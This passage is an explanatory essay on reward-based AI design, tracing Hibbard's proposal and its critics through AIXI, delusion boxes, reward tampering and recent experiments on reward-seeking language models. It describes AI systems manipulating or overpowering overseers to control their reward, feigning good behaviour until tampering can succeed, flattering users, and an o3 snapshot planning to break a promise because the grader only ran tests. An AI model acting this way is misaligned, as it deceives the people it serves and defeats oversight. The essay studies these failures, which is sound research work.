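A designer still can't specify the reward just by plugging in a word. In 2008 Yudkowsky used the name "magical categories" for simple terms, such as "smile" or "happiness", that a designer expects to convey all the wisdom the AI needs. He argued that people underestimate how complicated these categories are because they don't notice the moral reasoning they use in borderline cases. For example, Hibbard could see at once that a smiley face was not a smile because he knew he didn't want a machine to make smiley faces.

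Yudkowsky then supposed that the recogniser worked perfectly, agreeing with Hibbard about every human facial expression. An AI with this recogniser would please people for as long as that was its only way to get smiles. Once it became powerful enough, it would wire their faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of them. Hibbard would call this another weak version of his idea, since by 2006 he wanted the machine to look at people's whole lives and at what they said. That objection is fair, but each addition gives the machine one more sign of happiness to produce. Hibbard, by contrast, valued his wife's voice as evidence about her, and would have stopped trusting it if he had found that it came from a tape recorder.

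## Formal analysis and Hibbard's admission of error

Hibbard and Yudkowsky could argue for years about what a superintelligent machine would do because neither had defined one precisely. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, had produced such a definition in 2000 and expanded it into a book in 2005. Hibbard thought Hutter's theory supported him. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) cited a measure of intelligence that Hutter had developed with Shane Legg as one of several reasons for treating minds as reinforcement learners. In 2012, he cited Hutter's book to explain what was wrong with his own proposal.

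### An agent in one equation

Hutter called his agent AIXI, from "AI" and the Greek letter xi, his symbol for its method of prediction. It runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step it acts, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. It predicts by Solomonoff's method, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose juice has followed a light three times. A 10-bit program predicts juice again, and a 13-bit program predicts none. If these were the only two programs, the shorter one would have eight times the weight, and AIXI would give juice a probability of 8/9.

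AIXI then takes the action that brings the most reward on average across all the programs that fit its experience, weighted in this way. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) wrote the whole agent in one line. Without the small labels under the symbols, it is

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

This is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that fits the past and then produces a particular future, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. The bracket holds the total reward from the present step, k, to the last step, m. To the left of the bracket, each Σ averages over what AIXI might observe at one step, and each max picks the best action at one step. Finally, argmax returns aₖ, the action to take now.

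No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, though an approximation has learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. The definition still helps with Hibbard's question of whether a machine's misbehaviour would be a failure of intelligence or of friendliness, because a lack of intelligence could not explain bad behaviour by AIXI.

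In the equation, r is a number that arrives from outside, and no term represents the designers' reasons for sending it. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI could try to work out what they want, but it would get more reward by taking control of the button.

Hibbard later traced this problem to page 239 of Hutter's 2005 book. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an article on the same theory, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by "psychologically manipulating" their human teachers, or by threatening them. He added that this was not specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours could do it. He was less worried that AIXI would tamper with its own reward signal. He reasoned that tampering was unlikely to help it survive, so it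 would probably resist the temptation, as most people resist hard drugs.

### Rewards and goals

Dewey (2011) drew a more general conclusion in *Learning What to Value*. A reinforcement learner's only goal is to get as much reward as it can. Designers who want something else, such as clean streets or happy people, can only link the reward to that result. This works until the agent can break that link. It will then look for ways to get the reward without producing the result, and more intelligence makes it better at finding them.

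Dewey's remedy was an agent he called a value learner. It starts with many possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about which of them is right:

value of an action = Σ P(h | action) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and U is one of the possible utility functions. When a guest says "tea, please", a robot might become 95 per cent sure that the right function scores tea at 1 and coffee at 0. Bringing tea is then worth 0.95 and bringing coffee 0.05. The guest's words are evidence about what to do, as a programmer's words are in Yudkowsky's 2001 design. If the rule for evidence is good, the robot gains nothing by playing itself a recording of the guest's words.

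The weak point is P(U | h), because the agent helps determine h. If coffee is closer, the robot might talk the guest into wanting coffee. *Embedded Agency* calls this the human manipulation problem.

### The delusion box

At the same conference as Dewey, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined a cruder kind of cheating in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world that can rewrite everything the agent observes. The agent writes the box's program. In Hibbard's machine, the equivalent would be a screen in front of the camera, on which the machine could show itself a cheering crowd.

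They considered four agents, all as good at prediction and planning as AIXI but with different aims:

| What the agent seeks | Does it keep using the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | The box can show the highest reward at every step |
| A goal defined by its observations | Yes | The box can show the goal as achieved |
| Correct predictions | Yes | The box can show something easy to predict |
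| Knowledge | No | The box shows only what the agent told it to show |

The argument about the reward seeker is short. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, let 1 be the highest reward, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent expects perfect rewards in a world without a box. The first is larger when

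P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure that the box exists. At an average of 0.9, it must be 91 per cent sure. Higher rewards for honest work delay the cheating but don't prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent explores until it is sure enough to use the box. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard pointed out that the arguments were not complete proofs. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued before them that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

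The result about prediction shows why Hibbard's 2004 design needed to keep the processes rewarded for accuracy away from the machine's body.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the world to change the agent's code. They considered a simplified case in which the agent either keeps its own program or turns into a simpleton that always shows itself a reward of 0. A reward seeker with a delusion box gets the maximum reward at every step for as long as its program survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive. It is also more capable than a drug addict, because it can fake only the reward and still see the rest of the world accurately. Hibbard, with Hal in mind, had forbidden his machines any value in their own interest, but an agent that seeks only reward acquires such an interest anyway.

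### What Hibbard admitted

Hibbard (2012) posted *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* in September. The note covers the 2001 column and its restatements in 2004 and 2008. The 2008 version required any mind much more intelligent than a normal human to value everyone else's "long-term life satisfaction". The error, he wrote, was that the AI would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an example of the general problem that Hutter and Dewey had described.

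A small example shows what Hibbard conceded. Suppose people today would rate a future of good service at 6 out of 10, and a future in which the machine has altered their brains at 1. Once altered, they would sincerely rate it 10. The machine could also feed its camera pictures of happy faces while neglecting real people, who would then rate their lives at 2.

| Plan | Reward signal | Rating by people at the time | Rating by people today |
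|---|---|---|---|
| Serve people well | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Alter people so that they are easily satisfied | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Neglect people and deceive the camera | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A machine that maximises its reward signal will alter people or deceive its camera, whichever is easier. A machine that maximises people's actual satisfaction will not deceive the camera, but it will still alter people. Only a machine that scores the future by what people want today will choose to serve them well.

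Improving the recogniser would not prevent the alteration, because the altered people really are satisfied. This also defeats the answer Hibbard gave Powell in 2006. He argued that people with permanently stimulated pleasure centres would lack life satisfaction because they expect love, work and conversation, but a machine that can operate on brains can change what people expect.

Hibbard did not accept the smiley-face objection. He wrote that he had already explained why it was mistaken, and that his admission of "the true error" made it "moot". The smiley-face fault differs from the one he admitted, because a machine tiles the galaxy with smiley faces only if its recogniser mistakes a picture for a person. But he credited Hutter and Dewey with the objection that machines would alter people to please them, which his critics on the mailing list had been making since 2003. Schoon's bliss robots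 and Powell's satisfaction centres both illustrated it, as did Yudkowsky's 2008 example of permanently wired smiles, which assumed a perfect recogniser.

### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard had been working on a replacement for about a year. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed that an agent first learn a model of the world from its whole history of actions and observations, then score the state of the world according to that model. He gave the example of his dogs, which he couldn't see or hear but believed were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves, as his model represented them, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

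In symbols, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

where q is the learned model and z is one possible course of the events the agent can't see. The agent scores each possible course and weights it by its probability.

Hibbard tested this on a toy world of three switches. They change at every step by a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the opposite value once in a hundred steps. The agent sees two of the switches and earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which acts as a simple delusion box. While it observes the real switches, it can work out the third exactly. After one step without seeing them, its guess is right 99 per cent of the time, and after many such steps it is no better than chance. The agent would therefore earn fewer points by overwriting its observations, and Hibbard proved that it will not do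 so.

This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents computed utility from observations alone. But Hibbard gave two worked examples and no general theorem. His explanation also relies on the world being partly random. In a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned the rules can guess correctly without observing the world, so it has no reason to keep observing.

A larger difficulty is connecting the utility function to the model, because the designers must describe what the agent should care about before it has learned a model in which to find it. In the switch world, the description was "the variable that is not observed", and only one variable fitted. For a machine in the real world, Hibbard gave the example of a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The machine would have to find the parts of its model that matched John Smith and his health. The problem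 is now to recognise happiness in a model rather than in a camera image. That is progress, because a model can represent the difference between a contented man and a photograph of one, but somebody still has to say which part of the model counts as happiness.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) applied the idea to drugs. "Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats with implanted electrodes do. Hibbard wrote that he avoided becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model predicted that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he currently valued. He accepted that an agent with a bad model would fail, but thought it would fail in simpler ways before it wireheaded, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

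### Asking people as they are now

Hibbard's second repair depends on the word "now". An accurate model stops a machine from faking its camera input, but not from altering people. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, also from 2012, describes a machine built in two stages to address what Hibbard called a chicken-and-egg problem: learning human values requires a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it has already learned them.

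In the first stage, the system only learns. It uses records of conversations between people and many separate AI systems of roughly human ability to build a model of the world, including a model of each person. Hibbard proved that the learner has no incentive to do anything else. Its score depends on how well a model explains a completed history, so it can raise the score only by finding a better model. The proof works, but the design assumes that the systems that talk to people are safe, and building safe AI of human ability is a large part of the original problem.

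The second stage acts. To judge a possible future, it lets its model of each person explore that future in an interactive simulation and give it a rating between 0 and 1. Hibbard first considered asking the people who would be living in that future, and saw that this would motivate the machine to change them. He therefore had it ask each person as they were when the machine started:

utility of a future = average over people of f(rating by that person as they are now)

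The function f rises more steeply for low ratings, so that the machine puts more effort into helping the worst off. With f(x) = 3x − x², for example, raising a rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.25, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.13. The average covers a fixed list of the people alive at the start, so the machine gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. This handles the problem of population more neatly than his earlier scheme of counting the dead.

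The drawback is that the machine may go on serving the values of people long dead. Hibbard suggested that it should regularly relearn people's values and update the list, perhaps at every step, but admitted that this had its own risks. People might accept a small change each year that made them slightly easier to please. After fifty such changes, they could have become people whom the first generation would have rated at 1. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) still called it "an interesting question" how people would value futures in which their values had changed.

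Hibbard wrote that he could not prove that the second stage of his design "avoids all unintended behaviors", and noted that a modelled person would look at a future without living in it. His main reassurance was that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, so the machine would not cause it.

Hibbard had tried this argument earlier that year in a written dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. He began by saying that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but said that being able to learn values does not give a machine a motive to serve them. He compared getting the first superintelligence to serve human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. When Hibbard turned to extinction, Muehlhauser answered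 that most people think some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers would welcome a painless end to all suffering, and that designers would still have to define "human".

Hibbard is right that a few philosophers will not outvote everyone else if the machine averages the ratings of everyone alive. But his argument covers only outcomes that nearly everyone hates and can recognise as hateful in a simulation, and it depends on the ratings being accurate. The Singularity Institute, whose guidelines he had attacked in 2003, gave the paper its prize for the best safety paper at the conference.

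*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), his online book draft, gives a longer account of the fault he had admitted, which it calls "reward generator corruption" and illustrates with brain surgery. The name fits because people were part of what generated the reward in the 2001 scheme. The draft keeps the remedy of removing people's future values from the utility function.

### What remains of the 2001 theory

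Hibbard withdrew his technical solution but kept his theory of how minds work. In 2008 he had described a mind as a set of values, a way of learning behaviour, a simulation model and a discount rate, and the 2012 designs still include all four. The machine still gets its motives from whatever its designers tell it to value, so his claim that an AI should be controlled through its values also survives. He had also said in 2001 that the machine should predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, which was a small step towards scoring a model.

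Hibbard gave up the idea that the value should take the form of a reward, which broke the link between his safety proposal and his evidence from brains. Dopamine research had seemed to show that nature builds minds using reward signals, and therefore that engineers could do the same with a better signal. After 2012, animals with reward signals were instead an example of a design to avoid.

Hibbard told Muehlhauser that he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that maximises a discounted sum of utilities. That definition would include his new machines, so he could have used it to deny that anything had changed. His theory would then remain intact, but it would no longer be about reward.

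### Later results on tampering with reward

In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a limit on how well an agent can do when it can't trust its reward. An agent might read a reward of 0.9 in one room and 0.6 in another, knowing that either reading may be false. If it can rule nothing out about which readings are false, any strategy has a worst possible loss at least half that of the worst strategy. The agent can get around this limit by getting evidence about each room from elsewhere. If people in five other rooms say that the first is really worth 0.2, the agent can discount the reading of 0.9. A machine with a single hard-wired recogniser of happiness has no other evidence to check its reward against.

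Everitt's group later distinguished tampering with the reward rule from tampering with the information that reaches it. For the second kind, one remedy they analysed in 2021 was to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, which is essentially Hibbard's idea. They treated manipulating the people who give feedback as a further problem.

Armstrong (2015) had studied that problem in *Motivated Value Selection*, which sets out when an agent that learns its values will try to influence what it learns. Suppose a machine must ask a town whether it wants a park or a library, and thinks the two answers are equally likely. It can build a park worth 10 to people who want parks, or a library worth only 2 to people who want libraries. If it asks honestly, it expects an average of 6. If it first spends some of the money on advertising parks, the town will certainly say "park" and the machine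 can build one worth 9, so it advertises. Building the park without asking would have been better, because that park would be worth 10 to people who want parks and no less to everyone else than the one built after advertising.

Armstrong proposed an "indifferent" agent, which receives compensation whenever its values change, so it gains nothing by steering the change. The machine then has no reason to advertise, but it also has no reason to find out what the town wants.

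Another approach is to limit what can affect the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, presented a version of AIXI that learns not to seek power. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, and each episode ends when the door opens. It maximizes only the reward within the episode, so nothing it does to the outside world can help it. They showed that it will eventually learn this, given an assumption about how much memory it takes to model the outside world, and that it will come to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. The agent could still flatter or deceive the operator, though. The arrangement would also be useless to Hibbard, who wanted a machine that talked with billions of people.

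In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne set out the assumptions behind the general worry. They imagined a magic box that displays how well the world is going as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two theories equally well: that reward depends on the box, and that it depends on what the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a paper showing a 1 in front of the lens. For this to end badly, the agent must be good at forming such hypotheses, consider the test worth running, have no strong built-in preference for the first theory, and be able to overcome people who try to stop it.

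*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that an agent that controls its reward can give itself the maximum at every step for ever, even when it can't find a way to do what people ask. To protect that reward, it would need secure supplies of electricity and spare parts, and so control over much of the economy. If honest work brings a reward of 6 per step, successful tampering brings 10 per step and a failed attempt brings nothing from then on, the agent should try tampering once its chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. Until then it may behave well to avoid suspicion. Raising the reward for honest work to 9.5 would raise the threshold to 95 per cent, so a patient agent would wait longer before tampering.

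In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm questioned the assumption that a pure reward maximiser would become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. AIXI does have this limitation, since its equation places the agent outside the world. But the argument is less reassuring about real machines, which can read about computers and work out that they are running on one.

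Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that in most reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained system need not think about reward or want it. A dog that has learned to fetch the newspaper may enjoy fetching for its own sake. If Turner is right, training may never produce the kind of agent that the proofs about AIXI describe. A trained system might also have only derived values, which Hibbard thought would stay subordinate to reward. But Hibbard's machine was supposed to use its simulation model to search for whatever would bring more reward, so the more closely engineers followed his design, the less they could rely on Turner's objection.

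## Experiments on systems trained by reward

Turner's objection is about what training does to a learner. In 2001 engineers had few systems on which to test such claims, but they have since trained very large ones by reward. Hibbard's plan assumed that reward produces intelligence, that the learner takes the reward as its goal, and that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness will look after people. Experiments now provide evidence about all three assumptions.

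### Reward or prediction

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defended the first assumption in *Reward is enough*. Their co-author Sutton had helped to invent temporal-difference learning. They proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving a single aim, gaining reward. A squirrel that only seeks to avoid hunger has to tell good nuts from bad, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen might learn to persuade children to make less mess.

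They also conjectured that an agent learning by trial and error would acquire all these abilities if its environment was rich enough, though they did not say how much experience it would need. Their best example was AlphaZero, which received a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which programmers had previously treated as separate problems. The researchers expected many different rewards to lead to similar abilities, so the path to general intelligence might be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". This would support Hibbard's case, because human happiness would then work as well as hunger as a reward for developing intelligence.

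Hunger explains why good eyesight is useful to a squirrel, but the squirrel inherits most of its visual system, so it is a weaker example than it looks. Silver and his co-authors allow for inherited abilities, such as those of a newborn gazelle that must run from a lion before it has learned anything. But this means their hypothesis covers evolution as well as learning, which makes it harder to test than Hibbard's claim. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, found another gap. People can design reinforcement learners, so a machine with human intelligence should be able to do so too. Anyone who shows that agents can learn chess must next show that they can learn to design agents that learn chess, and so on without end. No list of abilities can therefore prove that reward is enough for every ability.

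Language models fit the hypothesis badly. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a large body of text, and only afterwards use reinforcement. Prediction alone gave the models grammar, a great deal of knowledge and some ability to reason, although Silver and his co-authors had argued that it might not be enough. Their reasons were that people use language for purposes such as making a sale, and that no collection of text can cover every new situation.

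Reinforcement adds a lot to a model that has only learned to predict text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded such a model for correct, properly formatted answers, and its score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

It is less clear how much of such a gain is new ability. A model that solves a problem on one try in fifty has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶). Training might raise its success on a single try from 2 to 80 per cent, which would be very useful, but its success over 256 tries would hardly change. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports this pattern for 250 difficult problems. After 100 steps of reinforcement, the model did better on a single try, but its success over 256 tries rose by only 0.4 percentage points. The training did more than make the model think for longer,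 since the trained model also scored 7 to 14 points higher than models steered to answers of the same length.

A model must also try an action before reward can strengthen it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models play a game in which a familiar key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes the best choice. When one in 23 decisions in the text they had learned from was a switch, models trained with one form of reinforcement learned when to switch in nine out of ten runs, and reinforcement closed 83 per cent of the gap to perfect play. When switches were rarer, reinforcement strengthened the habit of using the key and could leave a model playing worse than before.

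Hibbard was therefore right that machines would have to learn intelligent behaviour, but wrong to attribute most of that learning to reinforcement, at least for language models. These models learn many possible behaviours by predicting text, and reward then changes how often they use each one.

AlphaZero remains a good counterexample, because it began with random play and had no human games to copy. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind program that proves theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. Both programs could practise easily and check exactly whether they had succeeded, but a machine that learned to make people happy could do neither.

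### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that language models would soon reach the limits of human knowledge, and that the next generation of agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They criticised the usual way of rewarding language models, in which a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. A better reward for a cake recipe, they argued, would come from someone who had baked the cake and eaten it than from an expert who had only read the recipe. They called such rewards "grounded", and their other examples included how tired a user feels after exercise and how much a headache hurts.

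Silver and Sutton's proposal is close to Hibbard's, although they do not cite him, and it adds a second level. If a user asked for help with fitness, a neural network might build a reward out of heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would be the top-level goal, and would adjust how the network combined these measurements. If a machine began to turn everything into paperclips, people's alarm would change its reward before it got far. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. They admit that their approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

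Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems built on the brain's learning methods, agreed that such agents were coming but thought the plan for controlling them would fail. In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he pointed out that an agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward included signs of happiness and distress, the agent could get more reward by forcing or altering people to show more happiness. Hibbard had admitted this error in 2012. In Byrnes's view, the second level doesn't help because it only chooses from "a 100-dimensional snake pit" of rewards that an agent could game.

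Silver and Sutton's best defence is that engineers correct rewards all the time. When a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points, its designers could change the scoring. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will for a while, but he expects it to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee its programmers' corrections and work around them.

Byrnes also explained why the good manners of language models are weak evidence of how such agents would behave. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless they already want some. A reward-trained agent would learn about kindness in the same way, as a fact about what people do. A language model, by contrast, picks up human manners directly from text, because predicting what people write and writing like them are the same operation for it. Byrnes thinks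 people are kind partly because of something in the brain's reward system that nobody yet knows how to copy.

He argues convincingly that the proposed rewards can be gamed. He is less convincing when he writes that one can be "all-but-certain" that an agent of this kind that acts friendly is only pretending, because he argues in the same post that training can give an agent goals different from its reward. If so, it is hard to be nearly certain what those goals will be.

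### Keys and coins

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how an agent's goal can differ from its reward. They trained agents on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Their abilities had carried over to the new levels, but they had not learned to pursue the coin, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Putting the coin in random places in some of the training levels made this failure less common.

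Another of their experiments is closer to Hibbard's theory. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers then provided more keys than chests, the agents went on collecting keys they could not use. Hibbard had predicted in 2002 that derived interests would stay subordinate to the values they came from, but in this experiment the agents' interest in keys did not stay subordinate to opening chests.

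Hibbard could answer that the agents had stopped learning by the time the researchers tested them. With further training they would presumably have learned to leave the spare keys alone, as his machine would under constant reinforcement. The agents were also small networks that reacted to the screen and had no explicit model of the game to plan with. The experiments therefore support Turner's description of training, in which reward strengthens whatever led to it, but they don't show what happens to a system that understands it is being trained. A network that plays a coin game has no concept of reward and so cannot have reward as a goal, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and its own developers.

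### Wanting the grader's approval

A restaurant cook who wants customers to stay healthy and one who wants to pass inspections will keep equally clean kitchens if the inspector checks everything. But if both learn that the inspector will now look only in the fridge, only the first will keep scrubbing the chopping boards.

In reinforcement learning, a grader determines the reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests on a model's code, or another model that scores its answers. As long as the grader is right, a model that tries to write working code and a model that tries to get the grader's approval earn the same reward, so training favors neither. When the grader is wrong, the model that tries to get approval earns more.

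Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. They worked as follows:

1. They chose a matter of taste in programming, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
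2. They generated thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single ones.
3. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotes.

A model that follows its grader will use double quotes more often in the first copy, and one that follows its users will use them more often in the second. The grader's preference has to be set against someone else's, because in early trials models that read about only one party's taste often assumed that everyone else shared it. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or take it for a test.

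They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

The main experiment used four snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken from a run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law about coding style. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the later snapshots behaved much like the earlier ones, so the growing deference was specific to the grader. The increase was clear on some tasks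 and uncertain on others.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could finish its task only with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
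|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that leadership treats any lie as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would only run tests. It decided to make the promise and then break it, a plan it described as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor". The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, but each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. They found a similar difference in another test, in which a model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

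The late snapshot broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time even before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. This is still worrying, because its honesty then depended on what it thought somebody was checking.

Højmark and his co-authors measure how far beliefs about a grader guide a model's behaviour, but do not try to establish why. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it so that nobody changes its other goals. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, also separates reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The spinning boat hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that refrains from cheating only because a grader might notice is seeking reward,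 even though it behaves as its designers wish. The team, which included Meinke, also found that the two tendencies can occur together. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

A researcher who posts as vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and one negative result on a different model does not cast much doubt on the o3 measurements. But it does mean that reinforcement doesn't always turn a language model into a reward-seeker.

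Neither result refutes Turner's argument. If a model can think about graders, reward may strengthen that thinking, as it apparently did in the o3 run. The argument is a good reason not to assume that every trained system wants reward, but it doesn't rule out that a particular one does.

### Why some traits spread

If reinforcement sometimes produces reward-seeking, the next step is to work out when. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The same idea has a long history in biology, where the Price equation describes how a trait spreads through a population. Leaving out any change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next, the equation is

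change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is the trait, w is reproductive success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. In training, reward replaces reproductive success.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. It thinks about the grader in 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so in half of all answers. If training copied only the correct answers, the model would think about the grader in 60 per cent of the next batch. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance of 0.05 divided by the average w of 0.5 is 0.1. Thinking about the grader spreads because it occurs more often in correct answers, even though nobody rewarded it.

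*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy model. The reward depended only on how good an action was, but the researchers gave the actions an unrelated trait that was more common among good ones. The trait spread during training, and it declined when they made it more common among bad actions instead. A trait that no action showed could not change.

How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the spread of behaviours with an equation of roughly this form:

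change in log-odds per batch ≈ c × g × π(1 − π)

The log-odds measure how common the behaviour is, π is the share of answers that show it, g is its advantage in reward, and c is a constant for the training method. A behaviour seen in half of all answers has a π(1 − π) of 0.25, while one seen in 1 per cent has about 0.01, so the common one gains about 25 times as fast for the same advantage. Other industry reports had found that most behaviours relevant to safety are already in place before reinforcement begins. The Beam team confirmed that the model at that stage helps to predict these behaviours, but found that reinforcement could change their frequency greatly.

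Reward-seeking starts out rare, so on this account it should spread slowly. But working out what the grader rewards can help with any task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of coding test earns reward only on that kind of test. If training covers 1,000 kinds of task equally, each specialised trick gets a thousandth of the practice, while reward-seeking can get all of it. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training can make reward-seeking win however rare it was at first. Van der Weij and his co-authors also predict that more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, if the total amount of training stays the same.

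Trying to do what the designers intended also works across tasks, so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over good intentions. But if the grader is wrong on 5 per cent of tasks, a model that seeks its approval can get more reward on those tasks. Approval-seeking will then covary with reward, and training will favour it. A perfect grader would remove this advantage but would give good intentions no advantage either. In Hibbard's design, the grader is the recogniser of happiness, so a mistake in it would do damage by selecting for a machine that cares about the recogniser, long before any machine was powerful enough to make molecular smiley faces.

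### Rewarding satisfied users

OpenAI came close to testing Hibbard's third assumption by accident. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. One user who claimed to have stopped taking medication reported that the model's reply expressed pride in them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

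On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests, and users who tried it before its general release seemed to like it, but a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery.

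The episode supports Hibbard's critics, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Marcus Williams and colleagues had run a more controlled test in 2024. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting the model acted as a therapist, and in another it booked travel.

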